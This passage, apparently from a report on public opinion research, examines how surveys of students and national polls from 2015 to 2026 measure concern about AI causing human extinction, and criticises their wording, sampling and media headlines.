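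The first answer, chosen by 15% of the Bangladeshi students, combines the claim that AI will take every job with the claim that it threatens humanity. A student who expects AI to take every job may choose it because mass unemployment is itself a serious threat to humanity, without having thought about extinction. Another student may fear extinction but expect plenty of jobs to survive until then, and no answer fits that view. The true share who fear extinction could therefore be above or below 15%. Separate questions about jobs and extinction would have solved this problem.

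The students had also been offered an introductory seminar on AI, including its "potential threats", before the survey. Islam and colleagues designed the study to measure career anxiety, and the question is better suited to that. However, they overstate the result when they write that most students see AI as a threat to their careers rather than an opportunity. Only 31% chose either of the two gloomiest answers, and the most popular answer mentions new opportunities.

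Other surveys leave extinction out. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a survey of 139 students, most of them graduate students in computing and data science at a private American university, who rated their concern about twelve kinds of risk. The list included privacy, bias and autonomous weapons but not extinction or loss of control, though students could have read those into the item "general AI risks". These students may go on to build AI systems, but the survey cannot show whether any of them worry about superintelligence.

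Yu and colleagues also described ten uses of AI to students, such as a system that ranks job applicants, without naming the risk involved. Students expressed much less concern about these uses than about the named risks. If the same is true of extinction, a question that names it will produce more concern than students would express unprompted.

In research on students, "threat" often refers to personal harm. *Mechanisms underlying university students' perceived AI threat* defines it as possible harm to a person's own opportunities, skills, career or status. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat* includes lost privacy, academic misconduct and weaker learning. *Awareness and attitudes regarding artificial intelligence in medical imaging* surveyed 296 students in Ghana and found that 53.4% agreed that AI poses a threat, but the question was about job security. One student interviewed for *The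 impact of AI on education and careers* said AI is "gonna take over the world", which the researchers took as a prediction that AI would be everywhere.

The Tech (2025), the student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed 659 undergraduates in November 2025. About two-thirds were "very concerned" about relying too much on language models, and the newspaper put this everyday concern in its headline.

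### Student societies and their critics

Some students meet the argument outside their courses. Students at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and other universities have set up AI safety societies, which commonly introduce newcomers through a weekly reading group. Open Philanthropy has paid for some of this organising. Membership is a poor measure of student opinion because the people who join were already curious. A society can also grow because it has more money or because the field has more jobs.

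In July 2023 the *Washington Post* ran an article headlined "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the article's description of existential risk from AI as "purely hypothetical" and derived from thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". Critics in the article compared the claims to a religion and complained that believers obsess over one catastrophe and ignore many others.

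Huw Price, a philosopher, co-founded the Cambridge centre for existential risk with Martin Rees, so he is defending his own field. He replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He also points out that some of those giving the warnings, such as Stuart Russell, are leading scientists. Price answers the complaint about neglected dangers by saying that universities and governments can study both near and distant risks, though he accepts that time and money are limited.

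His principle is a good reason for some students to work on the problem. It does not settle how many should, or whether a donor's money has drawn in more than would otherwise have chosen it. The question about money is the more interesting part of the charge. "Fixated" looks wrong as a description of students in general. The following year, most of the Harvard respondents did not endorse the extinction statement, and half were worried about finding work. A small society could still be fixated with little effect on the results of a college-wide survey.

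Press accounts of individual students are more dramatic. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* retells a *Forbes* story about Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she was afraid that AGI would kill everyone before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Leaving MIT is a greater sacrifice than answering a survey, so it is stronger evidence of belief. But her story, like the testimonials from Bostrom's readers, can't show how common such reactions are. Futurism contrasts her with the many students who are dropping out to join AI start-ups, presumably because they expect to live long enough to benefit financially.

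## How surveys measure public concern and what they leave unmeasured

A national poll can show how common a belief is, as long as its question measures that belief. In a YouGov poll in the spring of 2023, 46% of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. In a survey that April by the think tank Rethink Priorities, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 4% picked it as the most likely cause of extinction. These results don't contradict one another, because the first measures concern, the second measures perceived likelihood, and the third measures which cause people consider most likely.

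### Agreement and worry

The simplest kind of question presents a statement and asks people whether they agree. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 American adults whether they agreed with a statement about the dangers of AI. According to Business Insider, 61% agreed, nearly three times as many as disagreed. This shows how many people will accept a claim when it is presented to them. Some people say yes to almost any statement, out of politeness or to finish sooner, so the format tends to exaggerate support for the claim. A pollster can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement ("AI poses no threat to humanity") and comparing the results.

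The exact wording of the statement also matters. Business Insider describes this statement as concerning an "existential threat to humanity" in one sentence and "risks to civilization" in another, and Gizmodo's headline, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*, gives a third version. Someone who expects fake videos to wreck elections might well see a risk to civilisation without expecting anybody to die.

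Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities polled Americans about the extinction statement on 2–3 June 2023, a few days after it came out. People can agree with a statement about priorities without feeling strongly about it, and Elsey and Moss estimated that most American adults do not actively worry about the negative effects of AI.

Worry scales are meant to measure the feeling itself. In YouGov's poll, 18% were "very concerned" about AI ending the human race and 28% were "somewhat concerned". Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could have taken "concerned" to mean how likely extinction is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. In its own April survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

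Rethink Priorities' question about worry in daily life covers lost jobs and every other harm from AI, so more people should have reported worry than on YouGov's question about extinction alone, but fewer did. Many of YouGov's 46% were probably reacting to an alarming idea the pollster had just raised. But Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worried about other national problems, and perhaps few people worry a lot about any of them. It also found that worry was most closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good, and less closely with expecting extinction, so a general worry scale is a poor guide to fear of superintelligence.

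Newer polls have the same ambiguity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Commenting on the results, a computer scientist at the university said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. "AI will harm humans" can mean either danger, which is a good reason to ask about each separately, as the poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) does.

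### Likelihood in words and in numbers

To measure belief rather than feeling, pollsters often ask how likely extinction is and offer a choice of phrases. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 17% called extinction by AI "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely". The question had no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the next decade or the next thousand years. Rethink Priorities set limits, and 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. Both figures are below YouGov's combined 44%, and the different answer labels may explain part of that drop. But the same people answered for both periods using the same labels, so the time limit clearly matters.

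People may also call almost any dramatic outcome likely. Android Central reports a YouGov poll for Yahoo in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. At least 13% therefore thought both likely. The two beliefs are compatible, since AI could help cure cancer and later destroy humanity, but a poll with only one of the questions would give a one-sided picture of these people's views.

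Asking for a probability avoids the vagueness of answers like "somewhat", but journalists can still report different figures as the typical answer. Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%, according to its later study of British opinion.

Numerical answers can also mislead, because some people say 50% when they mean they don't know. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 50 and 50%. The median is 3.5% and the mean is 16.9%. If the three who said 50% had no idea and the pollster excludes them, the median falls to 1% and the mean to 2.7%. Asking people how confident they are in their number, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard, helps distinguish those who believe the chance is 50% from those who don't know.

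The "1 in X" experiment by Karger and colleagues showed that the answer format can matter far more. The much lower estimates it produced aren't necessarily what people really believe, because they first saw examples of rare events, which may have pulled their answers down. Most people have probably never put a number on the chance of human extinction, and make one up from whatever cues they find in the question.

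### One set of answers, several headlines

The London research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% presumably did not know.

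| Answers counted | Share | A headline they would support |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | One in six Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% | More than a third see a significant risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | Nearly two-thirds see at least a moderate risk |
| Any risk, however small | 63% to 85% | Most Americans think AI could destroy humanity |

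The share of Americans who see any risk at all depends on how the 22% divide between "very small" and none. If 15 of the 22 points were "very small", for example, that share would be 78%. A sceptical editor could use the same answers to report that 63% of Americans did not call the risk significant or almost certain, even though 63% also saw at least a moderate risk. Leaving out the people who presumably did not know would raise the share seeing at least a moderate risk to 74%.

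The poll's margin of error is 2.2 percentage points. The choice of which answers to count moves the result by at least 46.

The 63-point total depends heavily on "moderate", the most common answer, which accounted for 26 of those points. It is also the middle of the scale, which people with no firm opinion often choose. One person might call a 2% risk moderate because the stakes are so high, while another might use the word for a 40% risk.

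Most of the coverage used the 63% figure, but some writers described a judgement of risk as an emotion. Landymore's headline calls the majority "terrified", and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* uses "fear". Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats the result as a sign of deep hostility to AI, though a person can admire a technology and still think it dangerous. *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, dropped "at least" from the finding that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 called the risk at least moderate. All of that 70% therefore appeared to call it moderate, when many of them had called it significant or almost certain.

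In the same survey, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% favored pausing the development of AI, 31% favored continuing it and 22% didn't know. Only 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters didn't know, so the share must have been well above 22% among everyone else, including people who did not vote. Surveys without a "don't know" option push such people to choose an opinion.

Politico later used the "at least moderate" threshold in six countries, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. More than half of adults in each country met it. Translators had to choose words for "moderate" in French, German and Spanish, so small differences between countries may come from those choices.

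### Rankings and open questions

Asking people to name the most likely risk does not measure how likely they think the other risks are. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which also ranked below climate change and asteroids. Yet 22% of the same sample had called extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years. Someone who gives nuclear war a 16% chance and AI a 15% chance would name only nuclear war.

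Rankings of political issues measure how important voters consider AI in general, not whether they believe it will cause a catastrophe. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, only about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two therefore did not think extinction likely, and presumably had jobs or some other harm in mind.

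Saying that voters "don't care" about AI is also too strong. A voter may rank it low because, like Ruth, the invented respondent who ranked it eighth, they think politicians can do more about rent than about superintelligence.

The result also depends on which concerns a survey lists and how many each person can choose. GZERO Media (2026) reports a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Because that question was about the future and the survey included countries such as India and Nigeria, the gap between a third and 6% is not good evidence of a difference in alarm.

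Survey questions about importance don't force a choice between priorities, so people can call everything important. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about 8 in 10 Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and majorities also wanted the government to limit environmental harm and grow the economy. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the reporters, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

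All of these questions mention AI, which prompts people to think about it. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, has used an open-ended question that asks people to name three things that might wipe out humanity in the next century, starting with the most likely. Anyone who lists AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware of the risk from AI, but answering "technology" does not count. In its latest survey of the American public, 24% gave a qualifying answer.

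This format is the best for finding out whether people think of AI as a cause of extinction without being prompted, though the question still prompts them to think about extinction. "Aware" is the wrong word for the result, because someone who has heard on the radio that AI could wipe out humanity might list nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic instead, and the Observatory would count them as unaware. The sample of 300 also gives a margin of error of about five points, which doesn't account for any bias from recruiting everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

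Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) reports a survey that used nearly the same question in Britain. Organisations in this field rarely ask such similar questions, and the similarity makes the two sets of results easier to compare.

### When the wording changes

Rethink Priorities designed its April 2023 survey partly to test whether the results of earlier polls would change if the questions were worded differently. It recruited 2,444 Americans through Prolific and statistically adjusted their answers to represent the US population.

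| Question | Earlier poll | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some AI research? | YouGov: 58–61% for, 19–23% against | 51% for, 25% against |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, as one does medicines? | Monmouth University: 55% for, 41% against | 70% for, 21% against |
| Will AI do more good or more harm? | Monmouth University: 9% good, 41% harm, 46% equal | 48% good, 31% harm, 19% equal |

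In one version of its question about the pause, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities told its respondents only that "some" had, and added that other leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities suggests that this more neutral wording explains why it found less support. But 60% still supported the pause when YouGov included an opposing argument, so a counterargument alone seems to make little difference.

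The results on good and harm are much further apart. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. It also offered fewer answer options, so people who leaned slightly towards "good" may have chosen "equal". Rethink Priorities could not tell whether the gap came from the wording, the answer options, Monmouth's earlier date or its smaller sample of 805.

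The two organisations asked about regulation in very similar words and still got results 15 points apart. If differences in date and sample can produce a gap that large, they could account for the whole difference on the pause, without any effect from wording. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster has to assign versions of a question at random within one survey, as AI Impacts did with its three extinction questions for researchers.

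Rethink Priorities also tested whether people were hiding their views. People might play down their fear of AI to avoid seeming unhinged, or exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive, but they have less reason to misreport what they think others believe. So the survey asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, compared with the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Either a little concealment or bad guessing would explain the gap. The researchers admit that more work is needed to ensure that such questions measure meaningful attitudes and not "pseudo-opinions", which people form on the spot when asked.

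### Psychological scales

Psychologists reduce the influence of any one question's wording by asking many related questions and combining the answers into a score. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale has 20 statements, 12 favourable ("I am impressed by what AI can do") and 8 unfavourable (one calls AI "sinister"). People rate each from 1 to 5, and researchers average the two sets separately.

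*General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 704 people, mostly students and 79% women, who completed a Hungarian version of the scale. The scale measures positive and negative attitudes toward AI with separate sets of questions. Answers within each set were consistent, scoring 0.85 and 0.81 on a measure with a maximum of 1. How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of both attitudes.

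Consistent answers show that a scale measures something, which in this case is a general liking or dislike of AI. Someone who resents chatbots at work and has never heard of superintelligence could get a high negative score. Averaging also hides individual beliefs, because a strong answer about danger is averaged with seven others. Bostrom would be hard to score, because he thinks both that superintelligence could end humanity and that never building it would be a tragedy.

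Measures of "existential anxiety" about AI are less relevant to superintelligence risk than the name suggests. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia. They used a standard questionnaire based on the theologian Paul Tillich's ideas about the anxiety that comes with being mortal: anxiety over death, fate, guilt, condemnation, emptiness and meaninglessness. They kept its 13 yes-or-no items and put "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each one.

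One survey paper reports that 96% of participants feared death and 87.7% felt guilt over potential AI-related catastrophes. None of its survey items mentions a catastrophe, superintelligence or human extinction. The items on guilt ask whether people feel anxious because of "feelings of guilt" and whether they are free of such worries, so a person could report guilt that has nothing to do with AI, such as guilt over an unkind remark to a sister.

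The answers to the death items show agreement by habit. Of the 300 participants, 271 said yes to "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", and 115 said yes to being "not anxious about death", so at least 86 said yes to both. The 96% figure is higher than the share of anxious answers to either item alone (90.3% and 61.7%), so it seems to include everyone who gave an anxious answer to at least one.

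Answers to an earlier question cast more doubt on the results. Almost half the respondents (143 people) said they didn't know of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT, yet they then answered 13 questions about how those developments made them feel. Either they invented answers or they ignored the added words and described their anxieties about life in general. The researchers also recruited through social media, in English, so the sample can't represent the Saudi public.

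### What research exists and what is missing

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, including 189 surveys of public opinion. The great majority of the questions are about what people know or believe, and few are about what they feel or do.

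The review finds too few high-quality studies that track opinion over time, too little systematic work combining the results, and too little use of validated measures, which are questions that researchers have tested to make sure they measure what they are meant to. It also reports that its own survey of the literature was not systematic.

A second database, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, shows how limited the tracking is. It lists 107 questions from 32 countries on how AI affects people's daily lives, but they cover only two points in time. It lists nine questions on goals for managing powerful AI, all from one organisation, in two countries.

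Some polls have been repeated. Ipsos surveyed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in the autumn of 2024 (Ipsos 2025) and again a year later (Ipsos 2026). Gallup and Bentley University have tracked general attitudes to AI in the United States for several years. These series mostly concern AI as a whole, and the Existential Risk Observatory's open-ended question is a rare one about extinction.

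| Design | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Single poll | Reuters and Ipsos, May 2023 | What people answered that week |
| Repeated poll | Existential Risk Observatory, Gallup, Ipsos for Google | Whether the total has changed |
| Same people before and after | Kestin and Soares (89 people at a talk), Anders (two classes) | Which people changed, but not why |
| Randomised experiment | Field (111 experts) | Whether a text caused a change |

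A repeated poll that questions new people each time cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. If 24% list AI as a cause of extinction in two successive years, the same people might hold that view both times, or half might have dropped it while as many others adopted it. A panel, which questions the same people each time, can distinguish these cases. Walter and colleagues used a panel, but they asked about AI scientists. No published study appears to have followed a national sample's beliefs about extinction by AI over several years.

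There appears to be no controlled study of people who read *Superintelligence*. Kestin and Soares questioned people at an event about a different book, without a comparison group, and the experts in Field's study read short passages for a few minutes. A controlled trial would give Bostrom's book to a random half of a large group and question everyone before and again months later. Even a simple survey asking a national sample who has read it would be new, since the evidence on readers so far consists of sales figures and volunteers' testimonials.

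Advocates have tested the kind of messages they use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested which of several themes might mobilise people, and existential risk came last among the 1,063 participants. That doesn't necessarily mean they doubted the risk, because someone can fully believe a warning and still do nothing about it.

The evidence also covers some countries far more than others. Dreksler and colleagues call the Global South "starkly underrepresented", and questions about extinction have been asked in even fewer places. The polls by Reuters and Ipsos, YouGov, Quinnipiac and the Existential Risk Observatory were of Americans, as were Jain's and the first of Politico's. Rethink Priorities' British survey and Politico's poll of six rich Western countries are exceptions. Larger international surveys tend to have broader questions. In 2025, for instance, the Pew Research Center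 asked 28,333 adults outside the United States whether they had heard of AI and whether its growing use concerned or excited them.

Many of the organisations that pay for polls have an interest in the answers. Google, for example, sells AI. The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, from Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, found widespread support for safety testing in nine countries, shortly before the British government hosted a summit on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, in the same month as its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. News organisations paid for many of the polls on extinction, and they have a reason to prefer striking numbers.

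These interests don't make a result false, and without such funders there would be far less data. But a funder can honestly get a result it likes by asking whether people agree with a statement instead of asking for a ranking, or by counting "moderate" answers as concern. Readers can check for this only if the pollster publishes the full questionnaire, including any earlier questions and all the answer options.

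## What polls of the public found from 2015 to 2026

In the spring of 2015, less than a year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 Americans and asked how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could one day threaten the existence of the human race. The Monmouth University Poll found that 44% were very or somewhat worried. When Monmouth asked again in January 2023, the share was 55% (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). Few pollsters have repeated a question about the end of humanity word for word, so these two figures are the best evidence of how American opinion changed in the years after the book.

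### The rise from 44% to 55%

The 11-point change is too large to be sampling error. Monmouth gives its 2023 sample of 805 people a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. Even if the 2015 sample was equally imprecise, sampling error would account for a change of only about 8 points (5.7 × √2). The "very worried" share grew from 16% to 25%, and the "not at all worried" share fell from 27% to 16%.

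Americans' pessimism about AI in general changed little over the same period. The share expecting AI to do society more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. Another firm had asked the same question in 1987 and got 39%. The share expecting intelligent machines to hurt jobs and the economy also barely moved, from 72% to 73%.

Monmouth ran its second poll two months after ChatGPT's release, when 60% of Americans had heard of products like it. The poll preceded the pause letter and the 2023 extinction statement, so neither can have caused the rise. Other possible causes in the almost eight years between the two polls include the spread of Bostrom's argument, the progress of deep learning and ChatGPT itself.

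Greater awareness of AI does not by itself explain the rise in worry. The share of people who had heard "a lot" about recent developments rose from 12% to 35%, but in 2015 worry hardly depended on awareness: it was 44% among people who had heard a lot, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing. If those rates had stayed the same while awareness grew to its 2023 level, total worry would have been about 43%. So people in 2023 must have been more worried than people with the same awareness were in 2015.

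Monmouth again found similar levels of concern in 2023 among people who followed AI news closely and people who didn't. This is some evidence against news coverage as the cause, though not very strong. In 2015, college graduates had heard the most about AI and worried the least, which could have hidden an increase in worry that the news caused among everyone else.

### Polls from 2018 to 2023

Other pollsters asked different questions. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports a survey for their research centre, then part of Bostrom's institute. They asked about machines that could do almost every economically important task better than the median person, a lower bar than superintelligence. In April 2023 YouGov asked about the end of the human race in two polls. That July the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new think tank that campaigns for regulation, hired YouGov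 to ask voters about the 2023 extinction statement, and published the results in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. The UK government asked people in nine countries about the same statement.

Quotation marks in the table show exact wording. The rest is shortened.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2015 | Monmouth University Poll, 1,005 US adults | How worried are you that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race"? | 44% very or somewhat worried |
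| June 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe, 2,000 US adults | What effect would high-level machine intelligence have on humanity? | 12% "extremely bad" (possibly extinction), 22% "on balance bad", 26% good |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll, 805 US adults | Same as in 2015 | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
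| April 2023 | YouGov, 1,000 US adult citizens | More or less the same | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| July 2023 | AIPI, 1,001 US voters | Do you agree with the 2023 extinction statement? | 70% agree |
| July 2023 | AIPI, same voters | Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | 76% believe it could |
| 2023 | UK government, nine countries | Do you agree with the 2023 extinction statement? | From 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea |

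The level of concern in these polls varies widely over time, mostly because the questions changed. The 12% in 2018 is the share who expected something close to the worst case, and the 76% in 2023 is the share who thought a threat was possible.

Zhang and Dafoe's respondents were much more likely to expect such machines to be built than to expect a catastrophe. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that the machines would exist by 2028.

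YouGov ran its second poll because critics had complained about the first, which asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of "profound risks" before it asked about extinction. In the second, YouGov moved the pause question to the end, listed AI with eight other dangers, and let people say it was impossible for AI to end the human race, which 10% did. The total was 46% again, so the question order had probably not inflated the first result much.

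In the second poll, before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Oddly, more were concerned about specific causes, with 46% concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Naming a cause seems to raise concern about the outcome, as it probably did in AI Impacts' survey of researchers.

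AIPI's 70% is the most quoted of these results. AIPI's stated aims include shaping public opinion, and its release gives both 83% and 86% for the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The 70% may still be right, but support for the same sentence was far lower in all nine countries the British government surveyed, possibly because the samples or answer options differed.

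### Autumn 2026

The polls of autumn 2026 followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and coincided with September's warnings from inside the AI companies.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the results of a Reuters and Ipsos poll of Americans in mid-September. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers their larger poll two weeks later. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), based on a poll with the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, has the fullest list of specific dangers. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) gives the exact wording of Quinnipiac's question about survival.

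| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–20 September | Reuters and Ipsos, 1,277 adults, in The Straits Times | Is AI having a positive or negative effect on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive, the rest unsure or no answer |
| 17–20 September | Same | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll, US adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
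| Released 30 September | Same | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so? | 52% people, 33% AI agents, 2% neither |
| 30 September–5 October | Reuters and Ipsos, 3,526 registered voters, in CNA | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% yes |
| 9–13 October | ABC News, 2,545 adults | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high |

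Quinnipiac's 73% is not directly comparable to Monmouth's 55% because the questions differ. Quinnipiac's figure includes anyone concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, whether through criminals or runaway machines. The 33% who were more afraid of AI agents have a fear closer to Bostrom's scenario, although "harm to humanity" need not mean extinction. Some of the 52% presumably fear agents too.

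In mid-September CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47% preferred slowing down and 30% preferred stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Respondents to that poll agreed more about safety rules than about any particular pace, with 86% supporting making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows them down.

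Comparing polls from the same firm can mislead too. In September, Ipsos found for Reuters that 39% of respondents called AI's effect on society negative. In October, it found for ABC and the *Washington Post* that 57% called AI bad for society. Nearly everyone in the October poll chose either good or bad, whereas half the people in the September poll said they weren't sure or gave no answer, so the 18-point difference doesn't mean opinion soured that much in three weeks. The positive share was also higher in October, at 42% compared with 11%.

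### Which trends rest on repeated questions

A trend is more believable when the pollster asks the same question of the same kind of sample. Six series come close to this.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten the human race (Monmouth University Poll) | 44%, 2015 | 55%, January 2023 | Identical |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters and Ipsos, in CNA) | About 62% of voters, August 2025 | 62% of voters, October 2026 | Apparently the same |
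| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Apparently the same |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters and Ipsos, in The Straits Times) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Apparently the same |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, in Roser) | About 2 for every 1 more excited, 2021 | More than 5 for every 1, June 2026 | Same answers, different introduction |
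| The US government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters and Ipsos, in CNA) | 49%, August 2025 | 57% of voters, October 2026 | Apparently the same |

The most surprising result is in the second row. The share of voters who thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind stayed roughly the same between August 2025 and October 2026, despite a bestselling book about extinction, a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings. Opposition to AI choosing military targets grew over the same months, so voters were not simply giving Reuters the same answers every time.

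The events may still have had an effect. The question was whether a catastrophe is possible, so someone who already thought so in 2025 would answer yes again even if their estimate of its likelihood had risen from 2% to 20%, or they had started losing sleep over it. A repeated question about likelihood or worry would have been more informative.

Pew's polls show the clearest decline in general opinion of AI. By June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, when it gave a short definition first and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". This may explain a little of the change, but surely not most of it. None of Pew's answer options mentions extinction.

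### Testing the rise in September

The Straits Times reported that a new high of 39% of respondents called AI's effect on society negative, up from 36% in August. Both figures come from samples, so the rise could be due to sampling error.

The newspaper does not give the August sample size, but the poll is most likely the one Ipsos (2026) conducted for Reuters on 21–24 August, which interviewed 1,215 adults. If we treat both samples as simple random samples, the test takes three steps.

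1. Combine the samples. Overall, about 37.5% of the 2,492 people gave a negative answer.
2. Work out how much the gap between two such samples typically varies by chance. This is the standard error, √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/1,215 + 1/1,277)) = 0.0194, or 1.94 percentage points.
3. Divide the rise by the standard error: 3 / 1.94 = 1.55. By convention, a result has to reach 1.96 to count as statistically significant.

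If opinion had not changed, two samples of this size would differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. The 95% range for the true change runs from a fall of just under 1 point to a rise of nearly 7. The rise is therefore within sampling error, though opinion may still have changed. With about 2,000 people in each poll, a 3-point rise would have just exceeded sampling error.

The case for a rise is slightly weaker for two reasons. Ipsos adjusts its samples to match the population, which makes them less precise than simple random samples, and its published margins of error (2.9 and 3 points) imply that the gap would need to be about 4 points to be statistically significant. Reuters had also been asking the question since March, and some month would have had the highest result even if opinion had not changed.

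### Why the dates can't identify a cause

Even a significant rise in September would not show what caused it. The August interviews came after the Hugging Face break-in, so comparing them with September's could not measure the break-in's initial effect on opinion. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the companies' calls for a slowdown all came between the two polls, along with other news. Reuters and Ipsos found that 69% of Americans had followed news of the companies' calls. When most of the country hears the same news within days, few people are left to serve as a comparison group.

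The 73% may not be a reaction to recent events, though readers could easily think so because Quinnipiac's release opened with the words "Following recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The share expecting more harm than good had barely changed since Quinnipiac asked the same question in March, before any of those events.

The effect of the older writing is even harder to isolate. Several of the people giving warnings in 2026 relied on ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had popularised, so a voter alarmed by Coxon may be reacting to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument without having heard of either. A voter who already knew the argument might also have found the break-in more frightening than someone who took it for ordinary hacking. In both cases, a national percentage cannot separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the event.

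Reactions can also fade between polls. Shortly after the pause letter came out in 2023, YouGov found 69% support for a six-month pause. In its second April poll, support was 61% with identical wording. The effect of the initial publicity may have faded, but YouGov had also changed the question order and surveyed only citizens.

### Who is more worried

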